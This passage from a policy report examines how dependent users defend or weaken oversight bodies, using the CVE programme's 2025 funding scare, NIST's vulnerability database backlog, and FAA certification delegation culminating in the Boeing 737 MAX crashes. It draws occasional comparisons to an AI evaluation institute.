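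Alternatives appeared just as quickly. On Wednesday a group that included CVE Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to secure the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence", according to a press release quoted by Government Technology. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre had launched a decentralised numbering system.

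It isn't certain that the outcry saved CVE. CISA later said that a broad review of its contracts had briefly delayed the renewal, which implies that it had always meant to renew. But on Wednesday Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding" that morning, according to Computer Weekly (2025), which suggests that the money had not been in place. He also thanked industry for its support. At a meeting that afternoon, a CISA representative said that support for CVE went "straight up to the top" of the department, according to the CVE Board's minutes (2025), though CVE may not have had support at that level the day before. Publicity probably settled a decision that had been stuck or in doubt.

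The protest came much faster than any from users of NIST's calibrations. Security companies use the service directly every day, unlike the factory with the voltmeter, and they had a closing date to react to.

### Funding after the extension

The extension ended in March 2026 without a second crisis. In January, the CVE Board (2026) had recorded an assurance that funding would not drop off in March and that planning extended well beyond then. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said that CVE had previously competed for leftover money in CISA's budget but was now among the items sure of funding.

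CISA remains the only federal sponsor, and the contract terms are secret. MITRE has repeatedly refused to show the contract to a member of the Board, and one person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". In a July article for runZero (2026), Tod Beardsley, a board member and former CISA section chief, still described CISA as paying for everything year to year. Both accounts could be right, since a programme can rank high in an agency's budget and still need new money every year. CISA has also lost staff and funding.

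CVE also has no basis in statute. Two House Democrats proposed an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would have written the programme into law, kept its appropriations available until spent and allowed voluntary foreign contributions. The amendment did not reach a vote in the full House. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office at CISA helped oversee CVE, thought legal recognition would be helpful but warned that detailed rules could stop the programme from adapting. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, that she was about to leave the agency.

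### The backlog at NIST

In February 2024 the contract for the analysts who work on NIST's database lapsed with no last-minute rescue, and work on new entries virtually stopped. The inspector general traced the lapse to a larger company's purchase of the contractor, which made the contractor ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST had known about this problem since July 2022. It did not have a replacement until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

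The database's funding fell short at the same time. CISA had paid NIST nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, but paid nothing the next year. The inspector general wrote that the responsible division chief was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST replied that the division had asked, and that one-off transfers of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025 had covered only part of the shortfall.

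NIST promised to clear the backlog, then about 13,000 entries, between June and September 2024. That meant processing about 6,200 entries a month, about 3,250 old and roughly 3,000 new. The inspector general calculated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300 a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000.

Better management would have helped. NIST had no strategic plan for the database and gave its analysts other tasks. When CISA began publishing its own analysis in May 2024, the two agencies used the same contractor but did not coordinate, and they duplicated work at least 21,000 times. But the number of new entries was also rising too fast for the existing team. Submissions grew 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that CVE had published over 67,000 entries in 2026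 by mid-September. That is nearly 8,000 a month, well above what the inspector general thought a full team could handle in 2024. Starks names AI as one cause of the increase.

On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every entry in its database. It had processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and to flaws in critical software, among others, as SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* also reported. Other entries stay in the database but are not scheduled for analysis unless NIST accepts a user's emailed request. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled". In May, the inspector general's report gave NIST until 25 July to submit an action plan, according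 to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

The change also made NIST somewhat less independent, because it no longer routinely scores a flaw that the submitter, often the vendor, has already scored. NIST officials had warned that submitters' scores could be biased, but the inspector general received no evidence of this and recommended the change to save about $800,000 over two years.

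His own test shows why the check might still matter. His specialists scored each of 69 flaws twice, working separately, and agreed completely on only eight. A vendor could therefore choose a flattering score that nobody could prove wrong. NIST can still correct scores that are clearly inconsistent with the evidence, but it will look for them less often. Its workload was enough to cause this change without lobbying from any company.

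### Free-riding

Users may save a service from closure and then let it decline because each can benefit from improvements that others pay for. Suppose 1,000 companies each gain $100,000 a year from a free database. If it is about to close, many will complain publicly, because each stands to lose $100,000 and complaining takes little effort. Now suppose another $5 million a year would clear the backlog and be worth $20,000 to each company. The total gain is $20 million, four times the cost, but no company will pay $5 million to gain $20,000. They could pay $5,000 each, but a company that refuses still gets its $20,000 if the others pay, so each has a reason to wait. Economists call this free-riding. NIST can't easily stop it by shutting out companies that don't pay, because its lawyers say federal law requires the data to be open.

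NIST's database fits this account fairly well. In the month to 7 April 2026 it had about 300,000 visitors a day, so the $3.8 million that CISA had stopped paying was less than $13 a year per daily visitor. In April 2024 more than 50 cybersecurity professionals did write to Congress and the commerce secretary, asking them to investigate NIST's poor communication. The letter's organiser told the inspector general that neither NIST nor the department had replied. CVE has had similar declarations of support. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a joint statement by technology companies, called the programme key to managing security flaws worldwide and noted that it relies heavily on American government funding.

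Hundreds of companies contribute labour by assigning CVE numbers and writing records, probably because this gives them some control over how flaws in their own products become public. In 2026 CISA announced a pilot that will let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find. This help keeps the catalogue growing, but each new record also adds to NIST's queue.

Companies might even have paid for CVE if the government had let them. Before the renewal, a commentator on Energy Central wrote in *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* that the CVE Foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over the contract, and that CISA had campaigned hard to keep it. If so, the threat of closure temporarily overcame free-riding, and companies no longer needed to pay once the government returned as sponsor. But this is one person's account, and pledges made during a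 crisis don't guarantee ten years of payments.

CVE's own funding now looks fairly safe, but more money would not have solved everything. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records had no machine-readable product identifier. NIST's analysts used to add the missing identifiers.

### The effect of substitutes

Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Lyons of The Register that the funding scare had dented confidence in CVE and might lead to competing standards, which would defeat the purpose of having one number for each flaw. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered.

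So far, most of the alternatives have ended up supporting CVE. Allor's foundation reconsidered its plans once the money was secure. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs its own vulnerability database, which an EU directive has required since 2022, but the database uses CVE numbers. ENISA has also taken a larger role in CVE and has overseen a group of numbering authorities since November 2025.

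NIST's analysis is easier to replace than CVE's shared numbering system, because a company can buy severity scores and product lists from a commercial supplier without waiting for anyone else to switch. The inspector general surveyed the signatories of the 2024 letter, and 75 percent of those who answered said they relied on NIST's database less than before the backlog, although 80 percent still agreed that it offered unique data. The respondents had already complained publicly, so they may be unusually dissatisfied. An AI institute's evaluations are more like NIST's analysis than CVE's numbers, because a developer tired of waiting can take its model to another competent tester.

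CVE's position could still weaken. According to CSO Online, people in Europe have begun to discuss amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, so that it refers to an identifier managed by ENISA rather than to CVE. Companies selling in Europe would then have a legal reason to adopt a second identifier, and they would worry less about the next threat to CVE's funding.

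## Aircraft certification and why the FAA delegates it

When NIST's database fell behind, its users could buy severity scores elsewhere. Aircraft manufacturers have no alternative to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control. They cannot sell an airliner in the United States until the FAA has certified it. If dependence protects any oversight body, it should protect the FAA. Manufacturers have defended the agency's funding, but they have had much more success in pressing for their own employees to do the FAA's certification work.

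### From design to delivery

According to the FAA's *How it Works*, a manufacturer planning a new airliner first briefs the agency on it, then applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA decides which safety requirements apply and approves a plan for showing that the design meets each one. If the design has a feature that the rules did not anticipate, the agency must also approve an "issue paper", which may pass through many of its engineering and policy offices.

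Years of calculation and testing follow. A wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. To show compliance, the company's engineers calculate the stresses, bend a real wing in a test rig and write up the results. Someone acting for the FAA then decides whether the results satisfy the rule, which is called finding compliance. Under delegation, an employee of the same company may make that finding.

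The type certificate covers only the design. According to FAA's *Production Certificates*, the FAA audits the factory's quality system before granting a production certificate, to check that the factory can build aircraft that match the design. A company may build for up to six months without a production certificate, but the FAA then has to inspect more closely, and FAA's *Production Under Type Certificate Only* warns of delays because the agency's resources are limited. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which states that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. According to Fortune (2019), an FAA inspector must then approve adding the plane to an airline's fleet.

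Foreign sales also depend on the FAA. Another country's regulator must accept the FAA's approval before an American aircraft can enter service there, and it can do so much faster if it trusts the FAA's findings instead of repeating the tests. Manufacturers therefore have some interest in the FAA having a good reputation as well as working quickly. James Viola, who heads the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade group for makers of smaller aircraft and components, warned a Senate subcommittee that the FAA's absence from international meetings made the United States look unreliable as a certifying authority (Viola 2025, *Testimony of James A. Viola*).

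### Who acts for the FAA

The FAA has long authorised private people, called designees, to make findings on its behalf. Under the older system it appointed individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and some working as consultants, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 1956 regulators also began to authorise whole organisations, and by the 1980s there were several such schemes. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced them with a single system (ODA) that covered more tasks and admitted more companies. The first authorisations, including Boeing's, followed in 2009.

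ODA let experienced companies authorised by the FAA appoint their own designees with little involvement from the agency. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of them. Boeing paid their salaries and benefits and supervised their work. Its managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the designees and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of queries reaching the agency. Designees thus owed a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers, and those who doubted a design could not freely call an FAA engineer to discuss it.

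The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 employees, of whom only 23 or 24 were engineers. There were more than 60 designees per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work to do.

Several widely quoted figures put the delegated share of certification at 90 percent or more, but they measure different things. The Transportation Department inspector general's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) reported that one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has said that designees perform more than 90 percent of all the FAA's aircraft certification activities, according to Claims Journal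 (2019).

None of these figures measures hours or risk. A finding about a lavatory door and a finding about the flight controls may each count as one activity. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the new and dangerous ones, so a company could properly approve 94 percent of the items if the 6 percent the FAA kept included the new and dangerous designs.

### Certification during government shutdowns

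When Congress and the president fail to agree on funding, federal agencies must send home staff whose work does not count as essential. This happened to much of the FAA for 35 days from December 2018 and for six weeks from October 2025, so manufacturers have twice seen how losing the regulator would affect them.

GAMA's president at the time told a House subcommittee that in the first shutdown the FAA stopped reviewing designs, conducting flight tests and approving issue papers (Bunce (2019), in *Testimony of Peter J. Bunce*). Manufacturers could not start new certification projects, except for minor work that the agency had approved in advance, and all the FAA's validation programmes with foreign authorities stopped. One company could not deliver at least four ambulance helicopters because the FAA had not tested their new equipment, and the company defaulted on contracts. GAMA estimated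 from surveys of its members that each week of closure delayed certification programmes by three to four weeks, because the FAA's few test pilots and specialists returned to full schedules. At that rate, the whole shutdown would have delayed a programme by 15 to 20 weeks. GAMA had an incentive to estimate high, but a delay longer than the closure is plausible.

In January 2019 a coalition of aviation groups wrote to government leaders asking them to end the shutdown, and listed halted certification among the damage (General Aviation News, 2019). *In Shutdown's Wake, Industry Unites on FAA Funding Bill* (Lynch, 2019) reports that after the shutdown they united behind a bill that would let the FAA draw on the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which aviation users pay into, whenever its normal funding lapsed. This defence was much more organised than any by NIST's calibration customers. But the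 bill also covered air traffic control, which airlines cannot fly without, so certification was not the only reason the coalition formed.

The coalition did not get what it wanted either. In November 2025, after a second long shutdown, Viola was urging Congress to pass a similar bill. The FAA had again been unable to accept new certification projects. It had also been hiring about 600 engineers, pilots, inspectors and other specialists when funding lapsed, and some of them might now go elsewhere. A new certification engineer needs 6 to 12 months of training before becoming productive. Viola asked Congress to extend the FAA's power to hire such people quickly, because manufacturers compete for the same engineers and can make an offer within days.

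The industry did win protection for one small office, the registry where buyers record ownership of aircraft. A government shutdown closed it in 2013, which held up nearly $2 billion in transactions. Business aviation groups then lobbied for a clause in the FAA's 2018 law to keep the registry open, and their trade association, the NBAA (2019), reported that it stayed open during the shutdown that winter. Registering an aircraft is paperwork that hardly anyone objects to, so Congress gave up very little by protecting it.

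Routine funding has been precarious too. Congress kept the FAA's programmes going with 23 short extensions before it passed a long-term law in 2012, and by April 2018 it was on the fifth extension since then, according to the Congressional Record (2018). Staff shortages also persist in parts of the FAA that companies depend on every day. Behm (2026), testifying for the inspector general, put vacancies at 33 percent among the inspectors in the office that oversees United Airlines.

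Delegation also changed how shutdowns affected different companies. Those with designees could keep approving some of their own work. Bunce said that recent certification reforms had "kept us functioning", and Viola gave existing delegation much of the credit for the work that continued in 2025. Small firms that needed the FAA for every approval were hit hardest. A large manufacturer whose employees can still make findings has less reason to fight for the return of government engineers, although it still needs the agency's involvement to start new projects and keep its own authorisation in force.

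Manufacturers lobbied for both a better-funded FAA and more delegation, often in the same testimony. In February 2019 Bunce urged Congress to protect the FAA's funding and to monitor whether the agency carried out the delegation reforms passed the previous autumn. He predicted that some officials would use the shutdown as an excuse to go slowly on the reforms.

### Queues, speed and delegation

Suppose an FAA office can review 100 items a month and companies submit 110. After a year, 120 items are waiting, and a new one takes about five weeks longer than it did at the start. The companies can't go to another certifier, so they complain to the FAA and to Congress.

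The FAA could hire more engineers, but Congress would have to fund them, and recruitment and training would take a year or more. Delegation is quicker and costs the government less. If company employees handle 20 of the simpler items each month, only 90 reach the office, and it can clear the backlog within a year.

However, the office now has to supervise the employees who review those 20 items. If thorough supervision takes as much time as 10 reviews, the office can handle only 90 items a month and the backlog never shrinks. It can clear the backlog only by supervising less or delegating more, and delegating more adds to the work it has to supervise. An agency that delegates because it has too few engineers will probably also have too few to supervise the delegated work.

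The FAA's own history of the designee system fits this account. Each time the programme expanded, the FAA argued that designees would work faster than its own staff and reduce government costs. In 2015, leaders of four of the six oversight teams the inspector general examined were worried about staffing and had a backlog of projects awaiting approval. The FAA told him that without ODA, American aircraft production and repair "would be unacceptably delayed".

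Boeing made the same case. Ray Conner, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told a House hearing in 2015 that certifying three major redesigns, including the 737 MAX, would be a significant challenge for the FAA, and recommended "accelerating the full use" of designees. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, described the motive to Claims Journal: "The bottom line of it in my opinion was speed."

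In the model introduced earlier, delegation greatly reduces *c*, the burden of oversight, but leaves *b*, the value of the service, almost intact because the certificate still carries the FAA's authority at home and abroad. A manufacturer would hardly benefit from abolishing the agency, since its designees' approvals would then be worth no more than any other company's assurance. It benefits most from an FAA that is secure and respected but does little of the checking itself.

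### The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to consider how to expand its use of designees. A joint committee of industry and FAA representatives, led by a Boeing executive and an FAA manager, then called for "full utilization of available delegation". The law President Trump signed in October 2018 contains almost the same phrase.

In that law the U.S. Congress ordered the FAA to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's ODA procedures manual. The agency could limit a function only if it concluded, after an inspection or other investigation, that safety and the public interest required the limit, and it then had to help the company regain full authority. A new ODA office had to lift existing limits on low- and medium-risk work whenever a company asked, unless the company had a documented record of doing that work badly. Congress also set up an advisory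 committee to recommend performance measures for the FAA. The FAA named the committee's members in 2019, choosing 17 from industry and two from unions.

The biggest change was in the burden of proof. Previously, an FAA official who was uneasy about a system could take the work back. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) found that Brian Morris, an FAA safety official, had objected to the change in early 2015, writing that Congress was asking the agency to "wait till we find a hazard before removing delegation". A union representing FAA inspectors warned that in practice this would mean waiting until people had died.

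The newspaper also reported that the FAA would now have to hand over responsibility for certifying almost every aspect of a new plane at the outset. The Act is a little narrower, because it covers only functions in a manual that the FAA has approved. But for companies such as Boeing that already had a manual, Congress told the FAA to approve revisions at the company's request and "in an expeditious manner", so the manual requirement was not much of a safeguard.

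Boeing and its trade associations wanted these clauses. They had argued since 2014 that slow certification was helping foreign competitors, and they complained that individual FAA employees interpreted the rules arbitrarily. In 2015 GAMA sent congressional staff a memo asking them to "fully implement" delegation. Boeing was in regular contact with the House aide who helped write the bill, and its lobbyists pressed the office of Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, where Boeing builds most of its airliners. Cantwell proposed the language on low- and medium-risk work, and it passed without debate. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) described the law as another win in a long-running Boeing campaign, but added that a government workforce struggles to oversee such sophisticated aircraft.

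FAA officials told Congress that the proposal would "not be in the best interest of safety", but they could do little more because federal agencies may not use public money to lobby. This is a problem for anyone hoping that industry will speak up for an AI institute, because companies can lobby for the version they prefer while the institute's staff can only answer questions.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the Act comes fairly close to a proven case of capture, with a documented intention, a lobbying campaign and a shift in policy towards what the industry had asked for. Whether the shift harmed the public is still disputed. The House committee's spokesman said that members of both parties had considered the FAA's concerns and disagreed with its reading of the text. Cantwell's office replied that experts had recommended concentrating oversight on the greatest risks. The Act can't have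 caused the faults in the 737 MAX, because the FAA had certified that aircraft in March 2017 under the older rules. In December 2020, after two MAX crashes, Congress struck out the words "delegate fully", according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code.

### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do without designees. The agency says its Aircraft Certification Service has just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists for the whole country. Boeing alone had more designees than that. Replacing them one for one would more than double the service's staff, and most of the recruits would have to come from the manufacturers, which pay for the same skills. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the National Transportation Safety Board, called doing without designees "simply infeasible". Regulators in Canada and Europe also delegate.

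Company engineers also know the aircraft better than a visiting official can. An FAA engineer who repeats a calculation for a familiar type of seat will rarely find anything wrong, and has less time left for a new flight-control system. Some government inspection is also a poor use of time. The inspector general found that about half of 123 findings from FAA audits at five companies were minor. In one case the FAA objected that a company used its marketing name on a technical document, and in another a complaint about informal notes left in a project folder took more than a year to settle.

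Supporters can also point to an excellent safety record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Extensive delegation was at least compatible with very safe flying.

The record can't show that delegation made flying safer, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect accident rates. It also covers only American airlines, so it leaves out foreign airlines' crashes in American aircraft, which are just as informative about the certification of a design as crashes in the United States. After the two MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head still cited one death in ten years, a figure that excluded the 346 people killed because they were flying with Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

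A more direct comparison began in September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA started taking weekly turns doing the final checks on new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA said that both were reaching similar findings, and in July 2026 it allowed Boeing to resume issuing all the airworthiness certificates for these models (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). This suggests that delegation can work when a company knows the regulator will check the next week's aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the approval of new designs, where an engineer has to judge something that nobody has built before and there may be no second opinion.

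### Warnings before the MAX crashes

Auditors mostly accepted the need for delegation but doubted the FAA's supervision of it. In June 2011, less than two years after ODA was fully in place, the Transportation Department's inspector general called for better monitoring of company designees and better training for FAA engineers. That November he added that some FAA offices were not dealing effectively with designees who performed poorly.

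Regulators grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after its new lithium batteries caught fire. According to AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, the National Transportation Safety Board later criticised the FAA's guidance and oversight, which had let the battery be certified without a critical safety test.

The DOT Office of Inspector General examined the subject again in 2015 and found that the FAA did not know how many people it needed. Its staffing model treated large and small companies alike and omitted the office that oversaw Boeing. Of 159 inspectors and engineers on six oversight teams, 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections. Supervision was even weaker at suppliers' sites, where six companies had 411 designees and the FAA reviewed the work of 16 in fiscal year 2014.

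One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing designees and checked nine. The inspector general's statistician wanted a sample of almost 60, enough to estimate the share of faulty work to within 10 percentage points with 90 percent confidence. With a sample of nine, the same formula gives a margin of roughly 27 points, so the inspector could have found no problems and still known very little about the other 390.

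The auditors also read companies' reviews of their own designee programmes and found four that recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure. These concerns were evidence of the conflict of interest that critics of ODA feared, but FAA offices had no consistent way of following up on them.

In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut the agency's engineering involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They wrote that the FAA's Boeing office already concentrated on "meeting Boeing certification needs" and put few resources into oversight. They did not believe that a company with so much money at stake would always make the right finding, and they thought audits months or years later were unlikely to catch an unsafe design before passengers were flying on it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX the following month and carried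 out the reorganisation in July.

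## The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. By 10 March 2019 two of the new aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases flight control software pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given a false reading. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not know how powerful the software had become.

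The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the certification. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records. They judged Boeing and the FAA more harshly than other investigators did, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test documents.

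### The engines and the software

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a competitor from scratch, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits unusually low to the ground. The previous model's engines had only 17 inches of clearance, compared with at least 28 on the 787. To make room, Boeing mounted the new engines higher and further forward on the wings.

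This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. On the MAX, engine thrust at high angles tended to raise the nose further. Pilots also felt the control column slacken during a tight high-speed turn that is part of the FAA's tests, though the rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

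MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors on the sides of the fuselage that measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column. But if the false reading continued, MCAS started again about five seconds after they released the switches. In its final form, it could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 of those 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after four rounds, and the pilot would be pulling much harder on the column to hold the nose up. To stop the cycle, the crew had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser and move it by hand.

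### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a 737 MAX. MCAS activated on the next flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was wrong and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The crew landed safely, but the captain did not mention the stabiliser or the cut-off switches in the maintenance log.

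The next crew therefore had no warning. The aircraft took off from Jakarta on 29 October as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

In November Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with an unexpected nose-down movement, but neither named MCAS. FAA staff had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

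On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Poor maintenance probably contributed to the Lion Air crash. Investigators rejected the photographs that the mechanic supplied as proof of his repair because they showed a different aircraft. Pilot inexperience is a weaker explanation, since both pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours.

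### How the FAA came to approve MCAS

Boeing had a strong financial reason to make the MAX seem as much like the older 737 as possible. In a contract signed in December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Avoiding simulator training became a design objective, and Boeing staff recognised early that MCAS put that objective at risk.

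In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react in time.

Boeing expected pilots to quickly correct the movement caused by an unwanted MCAS activation, and this assumption largely determined how much protection MCAS needed. Under FAA guidance, a failure with "major" consequences may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may happen at most about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may be able to cause one. Based on its assumption about pilots, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, so a single sensor was acceptable.

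If 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 1.2 million hours in total, and a failure that happens once in 100,000 hours will happen about 12 times a year. That rate is tolerable only if crews nearly always cope with the failure. If Boeing had treated its test pilot's experience as typical, it would have needed at least a second sensor.

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS outside the company. They agreed to present it as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. According to the committee, the same record shows that the team kept the name only for internal use. At this stage the FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing.

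Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, after finding that the MAX did not handle well enough near a stall at low speed. Air exerts less force on the tail when an aircraft flies slowly, so the stabiliser had to move further to have the same effect. On 30 March, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that could tilt the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. The original version had activated only when two measurements were high, one of which was g-force. The low-speed version dropped the g-force condition, so a single sensor could trigger it.

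Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond.

Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA's training specialists to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. They agreed, unaware of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

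In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot, a Boeing engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabiliser would be badly out of position. Boeing made minor adjustments. In August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours, without a simulator.

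By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 certification tasks, or 87 percent, up from 32 percent in 2013. These included the safety documents for MCAS. The FAA had originally kept the review of these documents for its own engineers, but gave it up as the system became more dangerous.

### What Boeing, its designees and the FAA knew

Boeing recorded the 10-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it had found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA and that no rule required it to do so. It also failed to update the certification plans affected by the redesign or to notify the FAA office that oversaw the company.

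Boeing also concealed a fault in a cockpit alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing noticed this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so Boeing had to deliver aircraft with a working alert.

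In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. Prosecutors later tried only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, known as designees, knew about these problems. One agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim. In 2015 another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a designee raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed or played down these concerns, and the designee did not take them to the FAA. At least four designees knew about the 10-second test, and one agreed to postpone repairing the alert.

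The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules. Nothing specifically required designees to report concerns about a design that complied with the regulations, and they could not easily raise such concerns informally. In February 2016 one designee wrote of a "crisis in confidence" because nobody could be sure that the FAA understood what it was accepting.

The FAA was partly to blame for its own ignorance of the MCAS redesign. Its test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign from taking part in the flight tests, but they did not tell the training specialists or the office that oversaw Boeing. No single official was responsible for the whole certification. The training specialists could have asked whether MCAS had changed since Boeing first described it. Engineers could also have asked what would happen if its only sensor failed, a basic question about any automatic control.

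### Four investigations

The FAA asked specialists from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had been unable to judge Boeing's work on MCAS independently. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) attributed this to the FAA's poor awareness of what MCAS did and its "limited involvement" in checking it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of undue pressure on Boeing's designees.

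The panel looked closely at Boeing's plans for showing that the design met the rules. The FAA had initially let Boeing approve about 40 percent of these plans itself, and later let it approve more. This did not seem common at other manufacturers, though the panel had not examined those manufacturers exhaustively. The panel still accepted delegation in principle, but it wanted FAA engineers more directly involved in safety-critical work and designees able to speak to those engineers without fear of punishment.

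Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, had meanwhile appointed a committee of aviation and safety experts. The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), published that January, used the MAX as a case study in a wider review. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, the committee concluded that neither delegation nor the certification system was broken, and that modified aircraft were not inherently less safe than new designs. It still made 29 recommendations, including better safety assessments and staffing.

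Reactions split largely along party lines. Ripon Advance reported that Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, welcomed the conclusion that dismantling the system could make flying less safe. Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who had proposed some of the 2018 clauses on delegation, wrote to Chao that the experts' work fell short (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell to Chao* (2020)).

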